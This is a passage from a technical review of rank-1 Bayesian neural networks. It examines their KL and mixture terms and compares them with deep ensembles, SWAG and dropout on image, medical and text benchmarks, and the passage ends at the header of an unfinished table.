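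Ordinary deep ensembles show the same pattern. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, compared independent training, which minimises the members' average loss, with joint training, which minimises the loss of their combined prediction. They trained eight kinds of ensemble from scratch on ImageNet, with 3 to 10 members each. Independent training had higher accuracy in every case, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Four of the eight are:

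| Type of network | Members | Independent | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.1% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.3% | 42.7% |

They define diversity as the average loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble. In the two-component example above, it is 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. The joint loss is therefore the average loss minus diversity, so training can reduce it by improving the members or by making them differ more.

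Members can differ without contributing anything useful. Suppose two members both predict 4.2 in a regression problem where the correct value is 4. If their predictions change to 7.2 and 1.2, the average is still 4.2, so the joint squared error stays at 0.04, but the average individual squared error rises from 0.04 to 9.04. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The errors cancel on the training data, but they may not cancel as well on new data.

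To test this explanation, they trained regression ensembles on four tabular datasets with the loss

average loss − β × diversity

Independent training corresponds to β = 0 and joint training to β = 1. Diversity on the test data stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose sharply near 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. At β = 1, about half of this diversity came from constant offsets, and it disappeared when Jeffares and colleagues subtracted each member's average deviation from the ensemble, which leaves the combined prediction unchanged. Members of jointly trained ensembles had also become dependent on one another, and removing a few at random damaged these ensembles much more than the others.

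On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training produced a larger gap between training and test loss, and the individual members performed poorly. Values of β above 1 are even worse, because the loss then has no lower bound and training can reduce it indefinitely by making the members differ. Since the problems usually appeared only as β approached 1, Jeffares and colleagues consider partly joint training a possible direction for future work.

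This is a plausible explanation of the result for rank-1 networks, but Jeffares and colleagues did not test it directly. They studied separate networks and measured offsets and dependence only in regression, where errors of opposite sign can cancel without limit. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which restricts such cancellation. In a rank-1 network, the weights in ∇M may matter more. They allow a component to keep performing poorly on some images, and let the components that already do well dominate the gradient of the shared weights.

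### The KL term of a mixture

The KL divergence could also keep the components apart. Let q be the average of the component distributions q₁, …, q_K, all with the same prior p. The divergence of q from the prior is the average of log q − log p under q, and an average under q is the same as the mean of the averages under its components. Adding and subtracting log q_k in each of them gives

KL(q ‖ p) = (1/K) Σ_k KL(q_k ‖ p) − (1/K) Σ_k KL(q_k ‖ q)

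The first term is the average KL divergence of the components from the prior. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the components, which here compares their distributions over weights instead of predictions, as it did earlier. Because this term is subtracted, the loss is lower when the components overlap less. *Interpolating between sampling and variational inference with infinite stochastic mixtures* (2021) uses the same decomposition, which it credits to Jaakkola and Jordan (1998). It calls the second term the mutual information between the sampled weights and the component they came from, which is how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the component.

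This reward is small. The density of q is at least 1/K times that of any component, so log(q_k / q) and its average can't exceed log K. The reward for separation is therefore at most 1.39 nats with four components and 2.77 with sixteen. By comparison, narrowing each of the 20,000 factors in the earlier example to a tenth of the prior's width added about 36,000 nats. Spread over 50,000 training images, 1.39 nats is less than 0.00003 per image.

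The components also reach the maximum reward long before they compute different functions. For two Gaussian components with equal spread and means two standard deviations apart, the reward is 0.34 of the possible 0.69 nats. If each component has 20,000 factors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two means differ by 0.01 in every factor, the distance between the means is 0.01 × √20,000 = 1.41, or about 14 standard deviations. The reward is then practically at its maximum, although the components' mean weights differ by at most about 2%.

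(The limit of log K applies when one choice of component determines all the vectors in the network. If each vector had its own separate mixture, each could earn up to log K. With 56 vectors and four components, that would still be only 78 nats.)

The exact KL divergence of a Gaussian mixture has no closed-form expression because it contains the logarithm of a sum. A common solution is to average the component divergences, which do have one. *Variational Adapter for Cross-modal Similarity Representation* (2026) justifies this for a two-component mixture on the grounds that the average is never smaller than the exact value, so it can't make the variational objective look better than it is. Trinh and colleagues instead write the divergence as an average cross-entropy minus the entropy of the mixture, a measure of its total spread, and replace the entropy with a computable lower bound.

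The released rank-1 code computes a separate KL term for each component and leaves out the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With the averaged log-likelihood, no term in the loss then depends on more than one component. For any fixed W, the minimisation problem is therefore the same for every component, and the loss is lowest when all K components are at the best single solution. *Interpolating between sampling and variational inference with infinite stochastic mixtures* makes the same point about minimising the average component divergence alone.

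Including the missing term would change little. A mixture can improve the full variational objective by at most log K over the best single component, since the average component can't do better than the best one. The objective therefore gives almost no reason to prefer four different solutions to one. Training a deep ensemble independently doesn't reward differences between members either. They differ because they start in different places and training doesn't bring them together. Differences between the components of a rank-1 network must likewise come from their starting values, but these components also share W and a prior that pulls their factors towards 1.

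### The number of components

Dusenberry and colleagues varied K from 1 to 16. Results improved up to eight components and fell at sixteen.

They suspect that smaller batches caused the fall. To keep memory use constant, they held the total number of rows fixed, so more copies meant fewer distinct images. With 512 rows, for example, a batch has 512 different images with one component, 128 with four and 32 with sixteen. Copies of the same image give related gradients, even with different factors, so 32 images with sixteen copies each give a noisier estimate of the gradient of W than 512 different images.

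This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment changes both the number of components and the number of distinct images. The shared weights may also support only a limited number of components, as Gorishniy and colleagues suggested for TabM. Holding the number of distinct images fixed would separate the two explanations. One could do this without extra memory by processing the components one after another and adding up their gradients before each update, but training would be slower.

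The drop at K = 16 shows that adding components has drawbacks even though they add few parameters, because each one uses computation and, when memory is fixed, leaves less room for new images. It doesn't establish a general limit on K.

### How much the components differ

Dusenberry and colleagues found that the components disagree on the predicted class more often than the members of BatchEnsemble do. They attribute this to the spread around each component, which they say helps keep the components from collapsing onto one another.

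The exact KL divergence rewards components for moving apart, but this can't explain the observed disagreement, because the reward is at most log K and the released code omits it. The reward does favor more distance between components with more spread, since wide distributions need means further apart than point estimates do to avoid overlapping.

Noise during training might also lead the components to different solutions. Each row of the batch has its own noise draw, so two components get different gradients even for the same image. These differences might instead cancel out over thousands of steps, and higher disagreement between components at the end of training doesn't show which happened.

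Two draws from a single component disagree on some images because their factors differ, so greater disagreement between draws from different components does not show that the components' centres are further apart. Suppose draws from different components disagree on 4% of test images and draws from the same component on 3%. Most of the disagreement would then be uncertainty within components, and only the remainder would be evidence of separate modes. In BatchEnsemble, two copies of the same member never disagree, so comparing one draw per component with BatchEnsemble's fixed members favours the rank-1 network. Comparing predictions from each component's mean factors would remove this advantage.

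BatchEnsemble can also be an easy baseline to beat, because Zamyatin and colleagues found that its members were nearly identical when they started from Gaussian values. Training both methods from the same initial means and on the same batches, with the standard deviations held at zero in one, would isolate the effect of spread.

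## Rank-1 networks compared with deep ensembles

Dusenberry and colleagues compared rank-1 networks with deep ensembles on three image datasets and one set of hospital records. They used a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, a 28-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a recurrent network, which processes a patient's record in order, for MIMIC-III. The rank-1 image networks had four mixture components. For each input, the Gaussian versions drew one set of factors per component and averaged the 4 resulting predictions, while the Cauchy versions drew four sets per component and averaged 16.

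The CIFAR experiments included two deep ensembles of four networks each. The large ensemble used full-sized networks and had 146 million parameters in total. The small ensemble used networks half as wide, each with about a quarter as many weights, so the whole ensemble was about as large as one full-sized network or one rank-1 network.

| | NLL | Accuracy | Corrupted NLL | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
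|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| One network | 0.159 | 96.0% | 1.05 | 76.1% | 0.153 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.143 | 96.2% | 1.02 | 77.5% | 0.129 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.128 | 96.3% | 0.84 | 76.7% | 0.080 |
| Rank-1, Cauchy | 0.120 | 96.5% | 0.74 | 80.5% | 0.090 |
| Small ensemble | 0.115 | 96.3% | 0.84 | 77.2% | 0.089 |
| Large ensemble | 0.114 | 96.6% | 0.81 | 77.9% | 0.087 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
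| One network | 0.875 | 79.8% | 2.70 | 51.4% | 0.239 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.692 | 81.3% | 2.24 | 53.8% | 0.117 |
| Rank-1, Cauchy | 0.689 | 82.4% | 2.04 | 57.8% | 0.142 |
| Small ensemble | 0.694 | 81.5% | 2.19 | 53.7% | 0.111 |
| Large ensemble | 0.666 | 82.7% | 2.27 | 54.1% | 0.138 |

On ImageNet, the deep ensemble consisted of full-sized networks:

| | NLL | Accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
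| One network | 0.943 | 76.1% | 40.5% |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.886 | 77.3% | 42.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.877 | 77.5% | 42.1% |

On MIMIC-III, the deep ensemble did best.

### Components with and without spread

BatchEnsemble has the same structure as a rank-1 network, but each member's factors are fixed values instead of distributions. On CIFAR-10, replacing the fixed values with distributions lowered the NLL from 0.143 to 0.128 with Gaussian factors and to 0.120 with Cauchy factors. The large ensemble's NLL is 0.045 lower than a single network's. BatchEnsemble achieves 36% of this improvement, the Gaussian network 69% and the Cauchy network 87%.

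On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Gaussian network was slightly less accurate than BatchEnsemble (76.7% against 77.5%), but its predicted probabilities were better, with an NLL of 0.84 against 1.02 and an ECE of 0.080 against 0.129. It made about as many mistakes but assigned them lower confidence. The Cauchy network improved on BatchEnsemble's accuracy as well, by three percentage points.

These gains can't all be credited to averaging over local uncertainty, because the two methods differ in other ways:

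- BatchEnsemble has no KL term, and regularisation can improve predictions even without any spread.
- As with dropout, noise during training could lead to better shared weights, and the benefit would remain if one switched the noise off for prediction.
- Each rank-1 component sees four times as many images per pass as a member in the original BatchEnsemble experiments.
- The Cauchy network averages 16 predictions and BatchEnsemble averages 4.

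### From 1 to 25 weight samples

A more direct test of local uncertainty is to keep the trained network fixed and change only the number of weight samples. Dusenberry and colleagues found that predictions improved when they increased this number from 1 to 25. Training, the prior and the shared weights are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the improvement.

Some improvement is expected whenever the samples differ. Suppose there are K components with S draws each. Let p be the probability that the correct label would get from infinitely many draws, and v the variance of that probability between draws from the same component. With finitely many draws, the averaged probability has a variance of v/(KS) around p. Because −log curves upwards, this noise raises the expected loss by approximately

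v / (2KSp²)

For four components, p = 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 between draws, the extra loss is about 0.0020 with one draw per component and 0.0001 with 25. Using four draws per component instead of one removes three quarters of it. Sampling noise therefore adds very little to the loss in this example, and averaging over the four components removes most of the noise even with one draw each.

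The improvement shows that draws within a component give different predictions and that a single draw represents the component imperfectly. It doesn't show that the component predicts better than a point estimate would, because averaging 25 draws could do better than using one even if the noise in the factors were harmful. Measuring the value of the spread would also require predictions from each component's mean factors, without sampling. If 25 draws did better than the means, local uncertainty would be improving the trained network's predictions.

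### An ensemble of equal size

The comparison tests two ways of using about 36.6 million parameters. The small ensemble gives each member separate weights and has no spread, while the rank-1 network shares its weights across members and adds spread.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the small ensemble had a better NLL (0.115) than the Cauchy network (0.120) or the Gaussian network (0.128). Its accuracy was the same as the Gaussian network's and 0.2 points below the Cauchy network's. On CIFAR-100, the Gaussian network and the small ensemble were nearly tied on every measure in the table, while the Cauchy network was about one point more accurate than the ensemble.

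The methods differ more clearly on corrupted images. The Cauchy network was 3.3 points more accurate than the small ensemble on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points more accurate on CIFAR-100, with a lower NLL on both. But it was no better calibrated, since the two had almost the same ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10, and the small ensemble's ECE was considerably lower on corrupted CIFAR-100 (0.111 against 0.142).

According to the abstract, rank-1 networks achieve state-of-the-art log-likelihood, accuracy and calibration on all four datasets and their altered versions. The tables support a narrower claim. No single rank-1 network leads on all these measures, a small ensemble has a better log-likelihood on clean CIFAR-10 images, and a deep ensemble leads on the hospital records. The Cauchy network's accuracy on corrupted images is the strongest result for the method.

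The reason for that result is unclear. Dusenberry and colleagues attribute it to heavy-tailed factors exposing the network to a wider range of activations during training. The extra draws at prediction time probably contribute little, since averaging mainly removes noise. The Gaussian network also has spread around four components, but its accuracy on corrupted images was no better than the small ensemble's, give or take half a point. Local uncertainty in general therefore doesn't explain the Cauchy network's lead.

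### An ensemble of full-sized networks

Rank-1 networks perform slightly worse than ensembles of full-sized networks on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the large ensemble has an NLL of 0.114 and an accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 0.120 and 96.5% for the Cauchy network. The gap in NLL is wider on CIFAR-100, with 0.666 for the ensemble and 0.689 for the rank-1 network. On ImageNet, the Gaussian network achieves 86% of the ensemble's improvement in NLL over a single network.

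The rank-1 networks outperform deep ensembles in several comparisons on corrupted images. The Cauchy network has better NLL and accuracy than the large ensemble on both CIFAR datasets, and the Gaussian network has better ECE on both. On corrupted ImageNet images, the Gaussian network is 0.8 points more accurate.

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, the small ensemble had a lower NLL than the large one (2.19 against 2.27) and a lower ECE (0.111 against 0.138), although it was slightly less accurate. The wider networks were apparently more overconfident on these images. The Gaussian network's NLL and ECE fall between those of the two ensembles, so its win over the large ensemble is little evidence that spread helps.

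The paper lists 146.7 million parameters for the ImageNet ensemble, which is not a multiple of the single network's 25.6 million. Four such networks have 102.4 million. The printed number looks like a mistake, because it is very close to the total for four of the CIFAR networks. It exaggerates the memory that the rank-1 network saves on ImageNet. A four-member ensemble would be about 3.9 times as large as the rank-1 network, compared with the 5.6 times calculated from the printed figures.

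### Memory, training and prediction

Rank-1 networks save memory, but they save little or no arithmetic. Each component needs its own pass through the network for every draw, even though all the passes use the same shared weights. The table compares the CIFAR models, counting one pass through a full-sized network as 1:

| | Parameters | Arithmetic per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 36.5 million | 1 |
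| Small ensemble, 4 members | 36.7 million | about 1 |
| Large ensemble, 4 members | 146 million | 4 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian, 4 components with 1 draw each | 36.6 million | about 4 |
| Rank-1, Cauchy, 4 components with 4 draws each | 36.6 million | about 16 |

The small ensemble needs only about one unit because halving a convolutional layer's input and output channels reduces its multiplications to a quarter. It uses as much memory as the rank-1 networks but needs only about a quarter of the Gaussian network's arithmetic, or a sixteenth of the Cauchy network's. A rank-1 network with 25 draws for each of four components would need 100 units.

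As with BatchEnsemble, the running time also depends on the processor's spare capacity. Sharing weights helps most when loading them takes up much of the running time. At four bytes per number, the shared weights take up about 146 megabytes, compared with 584 for the large ensemble.

In training, too, a pass over the data with one copy of each image per component takes about as much arithmetic as one pass for each of four full-sized networks. Additional passes require more arithmetic. If a rank-1 network trained for 250 passes and an ordinary network for 200, for example, the rank-1 network would process each image 1,000 times, compared with 800 times for the large ensemble and the equivalent of 200 for the small ensemble.

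The four copies and the intermediate values needed to compute gradients must also be in memory together, whereas the members of a deep ensemble can train one after another. A rank-1 network is most attractive when the main constraint is storing or loading several full networks.

### Tests on retina photographs

Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) released *Uncertainty Baselines*, a library with standard implementations of 19 methods, including Gaussian and Cauchy rank-1 networks for CIFAR and ImageNet. They omitted the legend from the paper's ImageNet figure to avoid ranking the methods. The library makes rank-1 networks easier to reproduce, but it is not an independent evaluation because several of the rank-1 researchers also worked on it.

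In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) used the library for a medical problem. The team included Dusenberry, Jerfel and Tran from the rank-1 paper. They trained 50-layer residual networks on 35,126 retina photographs from the United States to detect sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy. They then tested the networks on 42,670 photographs from the same source and 2,929 from India, which were taken with different equipment.

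They tried at least 32 settings for each method, then trained each method's best setting with six random seeds. Every Bayesian network averaged five draws per prediction. Their description of the rank-1 method doesn't mention a mixture, so their rank-1 network appears to have had one component. They also built ensembles of three separately trained rank-1 networks, which gives a mixture without shared weights.

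| | Accuracy, US | NLL, US | Accuracy, India | NLL, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 88.6% | 1.27 | 86.2% | 2.68 |
| Dropout | 90.9% | 0.29 | 86.8% | 1.07 |
| Rank-1 | 87.7% | 0.99 | 86.2% | 1.85 |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 90.3% | 0.60 | 87.5% | 1.60 |
| 3 rank-1 networks | 89.3% | 0.49 | 88.3% | 0.96 |
| 3 dropout networks | 91.6% | 0.25 | 87.6% | 0.92 |

A single rank-1 network was no more accurate than an ordinary one, and its probabilities were only somewhat better. In a two-class problem, always predicting a probability of 0.5 gives an NLL of 0.69. The rank-1 network had a worse NLL than that on both sets of photographs because some of its mistakes were extremely confident. Dropout, an older and simpler method, did much better.

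Combining three rank-1 networks helped considerably. Compared with the deep ensemble, the combination had a lower NLL on both sets and was more accurate on the Indian photographs, though less accurate on the American ones. This fits the idea that several solutions and local uncertainty complement each other. But the combination averaged 15 predictions while the deep ensemble averaged 3, and the three dropout networks had an even lower NLL.

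Band and colleagues also simulated a clinic that sends the most uncertain cases to a doctor and leaves the rest to the network. They scored the remaining cases by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen healthy one. On the Indian photographs, referring 70% of cases reduced this score from 94.2% to 67.4% for the deep ensemble and from 92.5% to 75.1% for the single rank-1 network. The score for three rank-1 networks fell only from 94.1% to 92.4%. Three factorised Gaussian networks did slightly better, rising from 93.2% to 94.2%, so this advantage is not specific to rank-1 factors.

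In a second task, the networks trained only on eyes with moderate disease or less and then had to recognise severe cases. The results were much worse for the rank-1 method:

| | Accuracy on severe cases | Out-of-distribution detection |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.4% | 44.0% |
| Dropout | 86.4% | 34.9% |
| Rank-1 | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 3 | 74.5% | 56.8% |
| 3 rank-1 networks | 69.7% | 65.6% |

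The single rank-1 network's accuracy has a standard error of 4.5 points, so its deficit against the ordinary network could be partly due to chance. Band and colleagues also found that the rank-1 network assigned low uncertainty to many of its mistakes on severe cases, so in a clinic no doctor would review those patients.

The last column gives the area under the ROC curve for using uncertainty to tell severe cases from the others, where 50% is chance. Three rank-1 networks scored higher than the deep ensemble, but a high score isn't necessarily desirable here. Dropout recognised most severe cases correctly and with confidence, which is useful for diagnosis but lowers its score.

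The choice of settings affected these comparisons. When Band and colleagues included some severe cases in the validation data, the deep ensemble's accuracy on severe cases rose from 74.5% to 83.1%. The rank-1 results did not change, which suggests that the search selected the same settings as before. Because memory was limited, they trained with one draw per image to fit batches of at least 64 photographs, and found that this worked better than more draws with smaller batches.

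### Tests on satellite images, wildlife and text

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested rank-1 networks more independently in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, using their own implementation and involving none of the original researchers. They used datasets from WILDS, a collection in which training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice, such as new camera locations or new customers. Most of their rank-1 networks had five components, to match five-member deep ensembles.

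Only one of the six main WILDS tasks involved training from scratch. In it, an 18-layer residual network estimated the wealth of African communities from satellite images. The rank-1 network was better calibrated than all the other methods, including deep ensembles and ensembles of Bayesian networks. The correlation between estimated and actual wealth was similar for all methods.

The rank-1 network has several components and also spread within each one, so this result doesn't establish that an approximate posterior can capture several modes without separate copies of all the weights. Seligmann and colleagues take the result as evidence that it can. A factorised Gaussian with only one mode was among the best-calibrated single models on the same task, so good calibration here doesn't require several modes. Comparing one rank-1 component with five would show how much the mixture contributed.

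The other five tasks started from pretrained networks. On photographs of wild animals, satellite images of buildings and microscope images of cells, the rank-1 network was about as well calibrated as the factorised Gaussian. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that its components did not capture several modes in this setting. On the cell images, which have 1,139 classes, both methods were much less accurate than methods that don't use variational inference. Deep ensembles improved on single networks in all three image tasks, even though their members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layers.

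The ranking was reversed on text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues adapted DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of product reviews. The rank-1 network and the factorised Gaussian were the most accurate methods on both tasks, while a deep ensemble was no more accurate than a single network. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's members started so close together that they all converged to the same mode during training.

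The rank-1 components may have had the same problem, since using several brought no benefit. The gain in accuracy therefore came from variational training around a single solution. But neither variational method was better calibrated than an ordinary network, and on product reviews both were significantly more overconfident.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* adds a 2026 comparison between the rank-1 method and a deep ensemble of five, on clinical, air-quality and text data.

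## Noise on hidden units and corrupted inputs

Rank-1 networks compared most favorably with deep ensembles on corrupted images. To explain this, Trinh and colleagues argue that randomly scaling a network's hidden units during training has much the same effect as training it on corrupted images. Their explanation doesn't depend on how well the mixture matches the true posterior. They call networks with this noise "node-based Bayesian neural networks", where a node is a hidden unit.

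### Random scaling in every layer

The networks use the rank-1 construction, with fixed weights W and a mixture distribution over the factors r and s. For an input x and a bias b, a layer computes

h = r ∘ (W(s ∘ x) + b)

and the activation function turns h into the next layer's input. (The paper writes z for the input factors and s for the output factors.)

A corruption adds some change ε to the input. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, point out that scaling can reproduce this change exactly:

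W(x + ε) = W(s ∘ x), with s_j = 1 + ε_j / x_j

For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and suppose a corruption changes x from (5, 1) to (5.5, 0.8). Scaling the original input elementwise by s = (1.1, 0.8) has the same effect, moving the layer's output from (7, 19) to (7.1, 19.7).

Rank-1 factors can't change an input of zero, so they can't imitate noise on a black pixel or a corruption that activates an inactive unit. In a convolutional layer, each factor multiplies a whole channel, so the input factors in the first layer can only strengthen or weaken each of the three colours. Any resemblance to blur or pixel noise has to come from deeper layers.

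A corruption also changes the output of every later layer. To first order, the shift g_ℓ in layer ℓ is

g_ℓ ≈ J_ℓ W_ℓ g_{ℓ−1}

where J_ℓ contains the slopes of the activation function. The slope is zero for an inactive rectified linear unit, so part of the shift can disappear on the way. Trinh and colleagues therefore put random factors in every layer, which keeps the imitated corruption strong and makes it more varied.

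### Two networks with different spreads

For one training image, different draws of the factors produce a cloud of outputs, and training lowers the loss across this cloud. The loss depends on the image only through the network's final output, so a corrupted version of the image should also have a low loss if its output falls inside the cloud. A more severe corruption may move the output outside the cloud, where training may not have lowered the loss. Ordinary variational inference fits the size of the cloud to the training data, which contain no corruptions, so Trinh and colleagues propose making the cloud larger.

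One experiment tested the idea with two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single Gaussian component and only the output factors random. The factors' standard deviations started near 0.16 in the first network and 0.32 in the second. They fell during training but stayed larger in the second network.

They then applied 19 types of corruption to one image, each at five severities. They mapped the last layer's outputs in two dimensions and drew an ellipse around 99% of the noise samples for the clean image. Most mild corruptions fell inside the ellipse in both networks, but a large share of the severe ones did so only in the network with the larger spread.

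A larger ellipse tends to contain more points whether or not the noise resembles the corruptions, so the map alone is weak evidence. The test scores are more informative. Over 25 runs, the network with the larger spread had a lower NLL at every severity. It also had a lower NLL on clean images, so part of its advantage may come from ordinary regularisation.

### Recovering an image from a noise sample

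If a draw of the factors acts like a corruption, there should be a corrupted image that has the same effect. To find it, Trinh and colleagues start from an image x and use gradient descent to search for an image x′ that minimises

½ ‖f_{r,s}(x) − f̄(x′)‖² + (λ/2) ‖x′ − x‖²

Here f_{r,s}(x) is the output for the original image under one draw of the factors, and f̄(x′) is the output for the new image averaged over draws. The first term makes the two outputs match, and the second keeps the images similar. A smaller λ allows a more severe corruption.

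Trinh and colleagues produced eight such corruptions for each of 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images. Each network's own corruptions hardly harmed it, but this was almost guaranteed, because x′ is constructed to give about the same output as x does under noise, and the network was trained to classify images correctly under that noise. Testing each network on the other's corruptions is more informative, and the network with the larger spread was more robust in this test. They describe this as a proof of concept that needs more experiments.

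In *Dropout as data augmentation*, Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015) searched for inputs that reproduce the effect of switching units off. They then trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on those inputs and the original ones, without dropout. Accuracy was about the same as with dropout, and slightly better on CIFAR-10. The equivalence may not carry over to larger networks, where a single input is unlikely to reproduce the noise in every layer at once.

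### A loss that rewards spread

One way to get a larger spread is to start with one, but very noisy gradients then slow training down. Trinh and colleagues instead add a reward for the entropy, or total spread, of the distribution q over the factors. If L is the usual rank-1 loss, the new loss is

L_γ = L − γ H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy and γ ≥ 0 sets the size of the reward. The KL term in L equals the cross-entropy H(q, p), which is the average of −log p under q, minus H(q). Writing it out gives

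L_γ = −E_q[log p(D | W, r, s)] + H(q, p) − (γ + 1) H(q) − log p(W)

A single Gaussian factor shows what γ does. Suppose that W is fixed, the prior has standard deviation σ_p, and the data term grows as ½aσ² with the factor's standard deviation σ. The part of the loss that depends on σ is then

½ (a + 1/σ_p²) σ² − (γ + 1) log σ

and it is lowest when σ² = (γ + 1) / (a + 1/σ_p²). Setting γ = 3 doubles the standard deviation. If the data don't constrain the factor at all, a is zero. Its spread then equals the prior's when γ = 0 and is twice as large when γ = 3.

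The new loss also corresponds to fitting a different target. Multiplying it by τ = 1/(γ + 1) doesn't move its minimum:

τL_γ = E_q[log q(r, s)] − E_q[log (p(D | W, r, s) p(r, s) p(W))^τ]

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence of q from a tempered posterior, which is the posterior raised to the power τ and normalized. With γ = 3, the target is the normalized fourth root of the posterior. Its peaks are in the same places, and if they are Gaussian, they are twice as wide.

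Trinh and colleagues call τ the temperature. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) follows the more common convention of raising the posterior to the power 1/T, so γ = 3 corresponds to T = 4. Temperatures above 1 give a warm or hot posterior, and those below 1 give a cold one.

Most earlier work had used cold rather than hot posteriors, because Bayesian networks often predict better with them on ordinary test data. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) attributes this largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. A hot posterior can still help on corrupted images, where the best posterior spread may be different.

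This loss replaces the mixture's entropy with a lower bound that depends on how much each pair of components overlaps. Separating the components therefore lowers the loss, which is not the case in the released rank-1 code. The reduction is at most (γ + 1) log K, or 5.5 nats for four components and γ = 3.

### One, two and four components

Trinh and colleagues varied γ and the number of components K in a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100, with five runs for each setting. Performance improved as γ rose, up to a point, and then declined. The best γ was higher for more severe corruptions. Raising γ past the best value for clean images therefore improves results on heavily corrupted images but worsens them on clean ones. Trinh and colleagues suggest that fitting a wider range of imitated corruptions uses up capacity that the network needs for clean images.

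With the best γ for each number of components K, models with one, two and four components performed about equally well on clean images. On corrupted images, more components gave better results, and the best γ was higher. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a mixture with more components approximates the true posterior more closely, so it can expand into regions where the posterior is high.

The results on clean images don't fit this explanation well. Deep ensembles that cover several modes outperform single networks there too, so one would expect a similar improvement if the four components had reached four different solutions. The components may instead have made the noise more varied, so that the spread of outputs covered more corruptions. Measuring how often the components' mean predictions disagree would help decide between the two explanations.

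They also compared random input factors, random output factors and both. The best results on clean images were similar for all three. On corrupted images, output factors alone did as well as both together, and input factors alone did slightly worse. Using both required a smaller γ, because the product of two random factors has a larger spread. This fits the earlier suggestion that two random vectors did best in the original rank-1 experiments because they added more noise.

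### Wrong labels in the training data

A larger spread also makes networks less likely to memorise wrong labels. Trinh and colleagues mislabelled some of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 18-layer networks with four components. As γ rose, the training loss increased much faster on the wrong labels than on the correct ones, even when most labels were wrong. Accuracy on the clean test set improved as a result.

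Their explanation is that memorising an arbitrary label takes more capacity than learning a general pattern, and the noise leaves too little capacity for it. The benefit comes from what the network learns under noise, so it doesn't require the final distribution over the factors to measure uncertainty well.

### Comparison with SWAG and deep ensembles

Trinh and colleagues mainly compared their node-based networks with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through late in training. They used 18-layer residual networks with four components and random output factors, and averaged 30 draws per prediction. On CIFAR-100, the node-based networks had lower error and NLL than SWAG, but SWAG did best on CIFAR-10. Results were similar for ensembles of five networks. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the node-based networks and their ensembles had the lowest error, NLL and ECE.

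A later paper, *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023), reports exact scores for the two methods and a deep ensemble of ten networks. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| | NLL | Accuracy | ECE | Corrupted NLL | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
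| Node-based | 0.127 | 95.9% | 0.006 | 0.82 | 78.2% | 0.09 |
| SWAG | 0.124 | 96.9% | 0.005 | 0.78 | 77.5% | 0.07 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.117 | 96.3% | 0.005 | 0.78 | 78.1% | 0.08 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | | |
| Node-based | 0.74 | 79.7% | 0.054 | 1.96 | 54.8% | 0.05 |
| SWAG | 0.73 | 79.4% | 0.038 | 2.03 | 53.0% | 0.05 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.70 | 81.8% | 0.041 | 1.99 | 54.3% | 0.05 |
| **TinyImageNet** | | | | | | |
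| Node-based | 1.39 | 67.6% | 0.114 | 3.40 | 30.4% | 0.05 |
| SWAG | 1.39 | 66.6% | 0.020 | 3.72 | 28.4% | 0.11 |
| Deep ensemble | 1.15 | 71.6% | 0.035 | 3.38 | 31.8% | 0.09 |

On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the node-based network slightly outperformed ten separate networks, although it was two points less accurate on clean ones. On TinyImageNet, the deep ensemble performed much better on clean images and slightly better on corrupted ones, except in calibration.

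The node-based network was better calibrated on corrupted TinyImageNet images than on clean ones. This may be because the noise lowers its confidence on all images. Its confidence would then be too low on clean images and closer to its accuracy on corrupted ones, where the other methods are usually overconfident.

Training took 18,093 seconds on CIFAR-100, compared with 4,528 for SWAG, because each training image needed four noise draws.

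### Noise during training only

If noise works like data augmentation, it should help even when it is switched off for prediction. Trinh et al. (2024) tested a method that uses noise only during training, Data Augmentation via Multiplicative Perturbations (DAMP). It multiplies each weight by its own Gaussian factor with mean 1. The finished model is one ordinary network with fixed weights. To use the same amount of compute as ordinary training, DAMP splits each batch into groups and uses one noise draw per group.

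The table gives error rates on ImageNet for a 50-layer residual network and a small vision transformer. The last row adds two strong forms of augmentation: MixUp, which blends pairs of images, and RandAugment, which applies random distortions.

| | Clean, dropout | Clean, DAMP | Corrupted, dropout | Corrupted, DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
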